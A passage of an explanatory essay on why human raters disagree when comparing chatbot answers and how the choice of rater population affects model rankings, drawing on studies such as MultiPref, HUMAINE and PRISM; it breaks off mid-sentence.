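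Ties can account for much of the disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one person who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. The remaining five had a moderate alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the cases where two of them differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their kappa averaged 0.68.

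The sixth person may have been careless or had different tastes. The agreement figures don't show which, and removing whoever agrees least tends to raise agreement among the rest.

High agreement does not prove that raters are measuring the right thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how a UCLA research team wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television. The coders agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

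### Where raters split over chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets whose creators had previously published only one combined verdict per pair of answers. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, choosing an answer or calling a tie, and marked their preference as significant or slight. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

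A study of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, called a pair of answers "diverging" if its raters disagreed about which was better, but left out pairs where every rater had called a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. This kappa is based on the squared distance between two raters' verdicts, so 0.268 means that the average squared distance was 73% of what chance would produce.

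These percentages depend on the number of raters. If each rater has an 80% chance of picking A, three raters will split on 48% of pairs and four raters on 59%. Two raters contradict each other, on average, on fewer than 39% of pairs, because when four people split three to one, half of the six possible pairings still agree. Some of the splits were sharp, though. Of 500 MultiPref pairs set aside for testing, 178 were diverging, and on 74 of those, raters had significant preferences in both directions.

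To find out why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Class | What the raters split over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
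| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
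| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database system). One answer was a first-person introduction describing the server as robust and scalable, and the other was a command prompt ready for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and one of 53.

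Unlike the other classes, the errors class involves facts. In one example, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer recommended a method for factoring numbers, and the other a method for listing primes. A rater who doesn't know number theory can judge them by little more than how confident each one sounds.

The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection that Anthropic made to study harmful requests, which probably explains why safety refusals are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

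Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste causes most disagreement and error causes little. I think the table supports a weaker claim. They inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, the kappas for their agreement were only 0.59 and 0.58. The samples also contained only diverging pairs, so we can't tell whether differences in length are rarer where raters agree. Most importantly, "errors" here means errors in the answers, and there is no category for a rater who misread, clicked the wrong button or would have chosen differently the next day.

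### Noise or signal?

People who label data for machine learning have argued for decades about how to interpret disagreement among raters. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace one side of the argument to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that every item has one correct label, which nobody can see directly. Software first guesses the correct labels from the raters' answers and uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater is wrong. It then revises its guesses, giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

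Reducing the influence of raters who appear to make many mistakes works well for a question such as whether a photograph contains a bird. For questions of taste, it also reduces the influence of raters who consistently want something unusual, because the software can't distinguish them from raters who make many mistakes.

Another view is that many items have more than one good label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example of someone who is asked "Everything ok?" and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", which could be read as a yes or a no. She introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences like this, as distinct from errors such as lapses of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. Plank cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible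 variation in at least a fifth of its data. She adds that researchers have largely neglected the problem of separating variation from error.

Kraus and Kroll try to settle the dispute by sorting tasks by how subjective they are. Counting how often the name Susan appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Judging whether a remark is sexist depends on the rater's beliefs and experience, which makes disagreement information worth keeping. Classifying images falls in between. They add that even in the most subjective tasks, some disagreement comes from tiredness or unclear instructions.

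Sorting by task is harder for chatbot answers, because one answer can contain several tasks. When Rosa asked about her café, she had only one vote to cover both a question of fact (whether answer B had found a real mistake in the rent) and a question of taste (whether it put this too bluntly).

Xu and Jurgens sort the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the raters. The text may be ambiguous or badly written. Causes in the task include vague instructions, the screen layout and the rating scale. Raters differ in values, personality and background, and they also make mistakes. These causes interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may cause no disagreement until readers from different backgrounds each find a different meaning obvious.

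They also mark whether each cause produces random variation or systematic variation, which has a pattern that software could learn, such as a certain rater always preferring short answers.

Systematic variation among raters can come from bias or error as well as taste, and random variation isn't always error. Arena's voters favour the answer on the left, though hardly anyone would value an answer for its position. People who don't check the rent might mistakenly choose answer A every time they saw Rosa's question. Repeating a question mainly helps us learn whether a person would make the same choice again, and we also need to know whether the choice reflects what the person wants.

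### Would the same person choose again?

Suppose Ana picks answer A with probability p each time she sees a particular pair, and Ben picks it with probability q. Ana agrees with her own earlier choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and Ben with his with probability q² + (1 − q)². They agree with each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the first two probabilities minus the third is (p − q)².

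If raters agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves, their tendencies are the same and all the disagreement comes from instability. If they agree with themselves more often, the gap measures how much their tendencies differ. In the example with 65% agreement, Ana and Ben might have identical tendencies, and each would then repeat their own choices only 65% of the time. Or they might have firm but different tastes, and each would then repeat their choices every time. This assumes that raters judge afresh the second time. They will look too consistent if they remember their first answers, and too erratic if their tastes have changed.

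Researchers rarely report how well raters agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that did. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items that had caused disagreement before, for each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later.

| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with others | Gap (percentage points) |
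|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 |

Overall, people contradicted each other on 33.3% of items and themselves on 25.8%. By the reasoning above, about three quarters of the disagreement would have appeared even among people with identical tendencies. Even so, a typical pair of raters on the offence task differed by about 25 percentage points in how likely they were to call a text offensive. That task had two labels, so its gap of 6.1 points is an average of (p − q)², and the square root of 0.061 is about 0.25. The largest gap was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, which people tend to think of as an objective question. Perhaps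 the raters had different standards for what "follows" means.

These tasks involved labelling texts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices when comparing answers. Participants chose between two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again, 75 in total, without being shown their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%), and in the other 24 they switched sides or no longer had a preference. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", though with so few cases this difference could be chance.

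Even among strong preferences, about a quarter didn't last three days. This was in a setting that favoured stable preferences, because people were judging help with their own questions.

Because raters don't always repeat their own choices, it is hard to infer differences in taste from the number of split pairs. Four raters with identical tastes who each repeated their choices 73.9% of the time would split on 46% to 49% of pairs, depending on whether the instability was concentrated in a few close calls or spread evenly. Zhang and colleagues found that raters split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a rate that could in principle arise without any difference in taste. This comparison can't be used to estimate how much of MultiPref's disagreement is noise, because the repeat test was tiny and the two studies used different people and different answers.

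Some instability also skews ratings in one direction, and collecting more votes won't remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests are. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the raters also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average.

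Inconsistent people may give lower ratings because they answer at random, rather than because they are more tolerant of harm. Random answers on this scale average 50, which is below a careful rater's average if most of the requests are harmful. Either way, their answers move the mean. Screening out such people in advance would be difficult, because demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

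Fixed taste and random error may not explain all disagreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's preferences also shift with the rater's state. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that tiredness and the order of questions change people's answers as they work through a task. If so, a rater may be consistent within an hour but answer differently the next morning.

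Abercrombie and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of agreement could show why raters disagree on an item. They proposed that an item is probably subjective if raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they do both. To check this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The labels had no clear relation to the agreement figures, and the two researchers' agreement on the labels was also weak, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

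### Watching people read and asking them why

Another approach is to observe how raters reach their verdicts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. The study had 300 raters, with three judging each of 1,000 pairs. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25.

In 54% of trials, raters reread something, most often the answer they chose. This rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. These patterns fit the idea that some disagreement comes from uncertainty, since people with firm but opposite tastes would presumably each decide quickly. The differences are small, however. Hard pairs could also cause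 both the hesitation and the disagreement, so slow reading doesn't show that a particular vote was a mistake.

The recordings are more useful for showing what raters missed. People often decided before reaching the end of an answer, and they skipped more words in the one they rejected. If the warning about the rent had been in the last paragraph of Rosa's answer B, some raters would have missed it, and their votes would have looked like a preference for encouragement.

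Raters in the same study also picked a reason for their preference from a short list, with options such as "more accurate" or "more concise". There was no statistically significant link between the reasons they gave and whether they agreed.

The reasons raters give for their choices may also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant had preferred an answer explaining that Venus is the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it for being specific and accurate.

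Wu's experiment shows that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, so a reason given afterwards is poor evidence of taste. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants couldn't see both answers while they explained, and some who hadn't reported the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

Raters' explanations may be more useful when people evaluate them later. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024), four people labelled 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. If a person rejects her own earlier explanation, that is good evidence of an error. If everyone accepts explanations for two different labels, the variation is probably legitimate. The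 study found that what looks like legitimate variation often includes errors.

But raters were reluctant to reject their own explanations. Of the 153 rejected explanations for the label "neutral", 92 were rejected only by the other raters. Counting those 92 as errors lets the majority decide who was wrong, which the method was supposed to avoid.

### What the majority label discards

Developers often deal with disagreement by keeping only the majority's choice, so a pair that splits five raters three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agree. The label doesn't record how strongly anyone felt, or whether the same people were outvoted every time. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the pairs with high disagreement.

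A small majority can also be due to chance. If 60% of a population prefers answer A, a random panel of three will still favour B 35% of the time. The result depends on which raters are included, too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

Majority labels especially underrepresent people who are consistently in the minority. Suppose that on every pair, the same 60% of people prefer the brief answer and the same 40% prefer the detailed one. With enough raters, the brief answer will be labeled better every time, and software that learns from these labels gets no evidence that anyone wants detail. Arena avoids this particular problem because it counts individual votes, so brief answers would win only 60% of the time.

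Zhang and colleagues tested what reward models learn from such labels. These models, which developers use in RLHF, score answers to predict which one raters will choose. A good reward model should give one answer a high chance of winning when people agree and close to a 50% chance when they split evenly. Trained on majority labels from MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry version gave its favoured answer an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed and 80% when they diverged. The figure was 82% when raters had strong preferences in both directions. Training on every individual vote lowered the first two figures to 67% and 66%, but the model's predictions still didn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. Automatic judges did no better. One picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and 74% of those where they diverged.

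They then built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer as well as an average. If people disagree about how good an answer is, the range should be wide. On MultiPref, this model predicted individual choices as accurately as the standard one, at about 66%. Given one pair with sharply diverging preferences and one without, it picked out the diverging pair 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. Some disagreement can therefore be predicted from the text and isn't random. Predictable disagreement isn't necessarily a matter of taste, though, because a difficult question with a hidden error could also split raters predictably.

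## Whose preferences are counted?

Raters who disagree can still show what people in general prefer, as long as they resemble the general population. Whether they do depends on how they became raters. Some are interested volunteers, some are crowdworkers paid to do short online tasks, and some are experts screened for their knowledge. Researchers can also recruit a stratified sample by dividing a population into groups (strata), such as age bands, and finding a set number of people from each. "Human preferences" can refer to the choices of any of these raters.

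### Arena's volunteers

Arena neither paid its voters nor asked them to register in its first months, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who liked trying the newest models, but had no survey to confirm this. They reported that, by January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The site has grown much larger since then, and in January 2026 Arena reported users in 150 countries. Its FAQ describes participants as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", but gives no proportions.

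Outsiders can learn a little more from a log of votes that LMSYS published in August 2024. For each vote, it records the two models, the verdict, the time, the language of the prompt, some measurements of the conversation and a code derived from the voter's internet address. It has no field for age, sex, occupation or country. The code doesn't quite identify a person, since an office can share one address and one person can vote from several.

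*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* follows voters over 16 months using these codes, of which the log has 491,867 for that period. On pairs of models that never changed, the most active 1% of codes cast 22% of the votes, about 28 times as many per code as the rest. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, so this change in standards probably had little effect on the ranking, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who used the votes to judge whether the answers were good enough.

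Arena may know more about its voters than it publishes. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* lists city, country, postal code and age among the data the company may collect, although this doesn't show that it has them for most voters. Arena's voters are probably younger and more technical than other chatbot users, but nobody can check this from the public log.

Self-selection can affect the prompts as well as the votes. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, whose volunteers tend to be people already interested in AI. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that visitors to such sites may come to test the models, and so type shorter, simpler prompts than they would for real work. Someone like Rosa, who pastes in her actual business plan, may be unusual.

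### Paid workers and experts

Researchers who pay raters can choose whom to ask and find out who they are, but this doesn't guarantee variety. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in an early Anthropic dataset, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Crowdworkers also select themselves, since they are people willing to do online tasks at the going rate, and they have a reason to finish quickly.

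Experts can catch things that other raters miss. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to re-judge 160 Arena battles without knowing which models had written the answers. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked claims with a search engine. They agreed with the original voter 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the student and the models. They agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed the lower agreement with voters mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But the students differed from ordinary voters partly because they had instructions, a search engine and a few minutes for each battle. Some volunteers might have done as well under the same conditions.

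Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to test AI, has lawyers, doctors and financial experts grade answers against written criteria. Its comparison of this method with Arena's is advertising, but the two methods do differ. Written criteria reduce the influence of a grader's personal taste and give more influence to whoever wrote the criteria.

A person's job may also affect which models they prefer. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 comparisons from users whose job titles they took from résumés. They found that people's preferences were related to their profession as well as the topic of the prompt. Arena's occupational leaderboards can't show this directly, because Arena bases them on the occupation associated with the prompt, not the user's own. The same legal question would count towards the law ranking whether a tenant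 or a lawyer asked it.

### Weighting a lopsided sample

When researchers know who the raters are, they can partly correct for having too many of one kind. Suppose that 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer model X to model Y. In a sample that is 80% young, X gets

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

If only 40% of the population is young, the true figure is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

The sample favours X, although most people prefer Y. Collecting more votes in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

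Census weighting adjusts each group's influence to match its share of the population. Here each younger vote counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times and each older vote counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, which lowers X to 48%. Weighting also widens the margin of error, because the result now depends heavily on the 200 older voters. The weighted result from 1,000 voters is only as precise as a vote by 500 people in the right proportions.

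Weighting also assumes that older people in the sample vote like older people outside it. Older visitors to an AI website might be retired programmers. If 40% of these visitors prefer X but only 30% of older people in general do, weighting still gives 48% for the whole population, when the true figure is 42%.

### HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied census weighting to HUMAINE, their ranking of 28 models. All three work at Prolific, which sells researchers access to paid participants. Prolific supplied the 23,404 participants and stands to gain if developers conclude that volunteers are not good enough. The data are public, so other researchers can check the analysis.

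Petrova and colleagues recruited participants living in the US and the UK in 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, and eight political groups (three American and five British). A person could take part up to three times, once each for their age, ethnic and political group. Participants earned £9 an hour, and a typical session took 15 minutes.

Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. Conversations had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Software warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and removed anyone who got three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. Participants then chose one of the models or a tie on five questions: which was better at the task and at reasoning; which communicated better; which conversation flowed and adapted better; which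 model did better on trust, ethics and safety; and which was better overall.

The groups overlap, which complicates the weighting. Wu and Bodhwani point out that averaging groups by their population shares, as in the example of model X, works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group. A 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of HUMAINE's. Petrova and colleagues therefore gave each language model a baseline skill θ, plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. Adding the three adjustments that apply to a particular rater gives u. For that rater, model A's advantage over model B is

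η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

The √3 keeps the three adjustments together on roughly the same scale as one. The chances of each verdict are then

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. If nobody ever called one, ν would be 0 and the first formula would be the Bradley-Terry formula with a score difference of 2η.

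The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates how much groups differ in general and uses this to constrain the estimate for each group. If age groups hardly differed, for example, the fit would pull all the age adjustments towards zero, so a few unusual votes in one stratum would not be mistaken for a distinctive taste. Petrova and colleagues then averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population, and added the result to the baseline skill. They describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political weights must have another source.

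Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. To see how much the order depended on the group, Petrova and colleagues measured how far a model's rank in each group was from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium moved much further:

| Age of raters | Rank in the US | Rank in the UK |
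|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 1st | 2nd |
| 55 and over | 5th | 10th |

A shift in rank can exaggerate a difference in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole age effect, because the strata had similar numbers of comparisons, and noise alone should have moved the ranks about as much for ethnicity as for age.

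Taste in answers may not explain the differences between age groups. People chose their own topics, and if older participants asked more about health and younger ones more about technology, they may have been rewarding different abilities in the models. Petrova and colleagues also didn't stratify by education or income, which could account for some of the differences.

A better sample doesn't make every question answerable. Participants called a tie 10% of the time when asked which model was better overall, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Most of their conversations probably didn't bring out differences between the models in these areas.

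### If one group chooses for everyone

PRISM, an earlier project similar to HUMAINE, covers more of the world with fewer people. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, also through Prolific, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The participants included UK and US samples that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Each person described their background and values, then held up to six conversations with models from a pool of 21. Two conversations were on any topic, two on something important to the participant and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

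The models' ranking changed with the raters' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. These shifts are weak evidence of differences between continents, because the order of the top ten models varied a lot between random draws of 100 people. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) also notes that PRISM's African participants came from a single country. The ranking changed with the topic too. A small open model called Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and badly when people could ask about anything.

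Kirk and colleagues then ran a simulation that is more informative about fairness. They drew a panel at random, selected the model it rated highest on average, and looked at how much other people liked that model. Larger panels made better choices for everyone. Panels of 100 American men chose models that suited the American public less well than those chosen by representative panels.

Panels of 100 white Americans made choices that suited the public as a whole better than those of representative panels did, but suited non-white people worse. White people make up most of the American sample, so their gains outweighed non-white people's losses in the average. A census-weighted score could likewise rise while a minority became worse off.

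No model was the first choice of most people in the American sample. The most popular one had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others, well above the 25% expected if participants chose at random. Some of the people who preferred another model may still have found the most popular one acceptable.

### Preferences that no answer satisfies

People can vote only for the answers they are shown, so votes from even a perfectly representative sample can fail to reflect what some of its members want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, tested how often this might happen. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people across the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race.

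Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was a Llama model's ordinary answer. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared the other three to differ along one of two dimensions on which people differ in international surveys of values. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. For example, someone struggling with a loss might want comfort from her faith or purely secular advice.

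People in every country varied widely on both. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and another model classified the answers. Nearly all the answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from a single model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer.

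The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant picked the ordinary Llama answer, and the researchers designed the other answers to bring out differences in values, so the other 59% of people do not necessarily dislike what chatbots write. The result shows, however, that a religious voter on a site like Arena might often have to choose between two secular answers. Her vote would then count fully towards the ranking even though neither answer was what she most wanted.

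Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this work to build a dataset, Community Alignment, to try to avoid the problem. They paid 3,603 people in the same five countries between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, to choose among four answers at a time. Raters had to complete training and pass attention tests, and held conversations of two to four turns. In the first turn, three of the four answers came from a model prompted to make them differ, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

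Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country. Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoid calling this subset representative because, unlike the YouGov survey, it doesn't also match on education and region. The dataset's unusually varied answers make it well suited to studying how people differ, but less suited to ranking models by what they normally write.

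Another way round the problem is to ask people what they want before showing them any answers. PRISM's participants had each written a few sentences on how an AI should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted all 1,500 replies by the values in them. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of replies, followed by friendliness and care at 23%.

Even the people who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and a few wanted facts that others would call politically incorrect. Other requests conflicted. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% were against. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will say), 65% wanted them and 23% objected.

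The replies are first thoughts, averaging 40 words, and people may not have asked for things they already get. Sorting the replies also took judgement, and two people who coded the same ones reached a kappa of only 0.49. Still, the conflicts are hard to attribute to careless rating, because participants stated their preferences in their own words.

### Which population is the right one?

Anyone can vote on Arena. LMArena told its voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release, and argued that everyone should therefore be able to contribute. But open voting does not ensure that groups are counted in proportion to their size, since presumably few people with little time, little English or no interest in chatbots vote.

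If a ranking is advice on which model to use, the people who use chatbots have the best claim to decide it, because they have experience of the product and will live with the result. Their preferences can be counted by vote or by person. Arena counts votes, so a person who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of a person who votes once. That makes sense for predicting how well a model will handle the next request, but not for finding out what most users prefer. Counting only current users also leaves out people whom current models don't suit. Developers could learn a lot from someone who tried a chatbot in Hindi, got a poor answer and gave up, but her preferences aren't counted.

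Chatbots also affect people who don't use them, such as a landlord who receives a firmer letter because a tenant asked a chatbot for one. Kirk and colleagues warn that what raters want may conflict with other people's interests, which is a reason to ask those people too. It is hard to work out who they are and how much each should count, but this may be manageable for a narrow use. A hospital that wants a model to draft letters to patients, for example, could ask patients as well as doctors.

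The case for experts is strongest where an answer can be wrong. An accountant would notice that Rosa's rent is far too low, but can't say whether a blunt warning would make her stop reading. Experts also bring their other preferences to the ratings. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, people with graduate or professional degrees were 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness, after controlling for other traits. A panel of such people might rank curt models higher than most users would. Expertise can also come from experience, and disabled people may be better judges than a linguist of whether an answer is demeaning to disabled people.

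The argument for asking everyone is political. A few companies decide how widely used models talk about religion, or when they refuse to help, and these decisions affect people who never agreed to them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale agree with Gabriel that people should settle such questions through a fair and democratic process. Asking a random sample of the public is one way to approximate that process. But many people in the sample would have little experience with chatbots and might give the kind of arbitrary answers that Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes. A random sample would also give minorities only a proportional share of the votes, and protecting them from being outvoted would require a different kind of ranking.

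Even with its weighting, HUMAINE represents only people in the US and the UK, who together make up about 5% of the world's population. A ranking weighted by world population would give India and China over a third of the total weight.

The right population therefore depends on what decision the ranking will inform. A firm choosing software for its accountants should ask accountants, and doesn't need a sample that represents the general population. A claim that a model is best aligned with "human preferences", with no group named, is much harder to support, because taken literally it is about everyone, and none of these samples comes close to representing everyone.

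### The trouble with demographic groups

Choosing a population usually means describing it by traits such as age, sex and ethnicity, which are only rough guides to what people want. In the example of model X, 40% of younger people prefer the other model. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using such labels to define a population and to check whether a sample matches it, but not assuming that a group has a single viewpoint. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that most men and most women didn't ask for friendliness and care, although men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it than women, one of the largest differences they found.

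The categories also limit which differences researchers can find. Petrova and colleagues recruited by party for HUMAINE, so they could show a difference by party but not by gender or education, which they left for later work.

Dividing raters by more categories soon leaves too few comparisons in each group. HUMAINE's age, ethnic and political groups can combine in 36 ways in the US and 60 in the UK. Its roughly 24,000 comparisons average 250 per combination, which is less than one for each of the 378 possible pairs of its 28 models. This is a good reason to add up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, but that method can't detect a preference specific to, say, young conservatives. Splitting further by two genders and four levels of education would leave about 31 comparisons per combination.

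Researchers could instead group people by how they vote, regardless of age or party, but this requires many votes from each person. The median rater made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. Arena's public log averages fewer than four votes per voter code.

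## Would different raters or votes change the order?

Raters can disagree about many pairs of answers and still produce the same ranking, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Suppose experts and crowdworkers judge the same 1,000 pairs from models X and Y and pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If the crowdworkers prefer Y in 48 of those 92 and X in the other 44, their win rate for Y is only 0.4 percentage points higher than the experts'. If they prefer Y in all 92, it is 9.2 points higher, and whether the order changes depends on how far ahead the experts put X.

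### Two pools of raters, one ranking

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so an expert "majority" often depends on a rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts still disagreed with the crowdworkers on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups preferred opposite answers on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

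Jha then ranked the six models twice, once from the experts' verdicts and once from the crowdworkers', and got the same order. People also judged pairs of answers from six other models to the 80 test questions in MT-Bench. The benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases, but their rankings of the models were identical.

The 9.2% figure is probably low for MultiPref as a whole, since pairs on which both pools are unanimous tend to be easier. On the full dataset, Jha tried four rules for settling split verdicts. The share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, but the two rankings still matched under three of the rules. The fourth rule moved four of the six models. It always put answer A ahead of a tie and a tie ahead of answer B, although verdicts in the dataset favoured B by 1.78 to 1. Jha treats the result as an artefact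 because the mirror-image rule changed nothing.

A ranking can be stable even if the individual verdicts behind it are unreliable, because errors can cancel when many verdicts are combined. Errors have less chance to cancel when developers train reward models on individual verdicts or check automatic judges against them. The three automatic judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

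### How far apart do the models have to be?

The order could have held because the choice of raters hardly matters, or because no two models were close enough to swap. To find out, Jha measured how much each model's win rate changed between the two pools. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours swap if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two such changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so if it follows a normal distribution,

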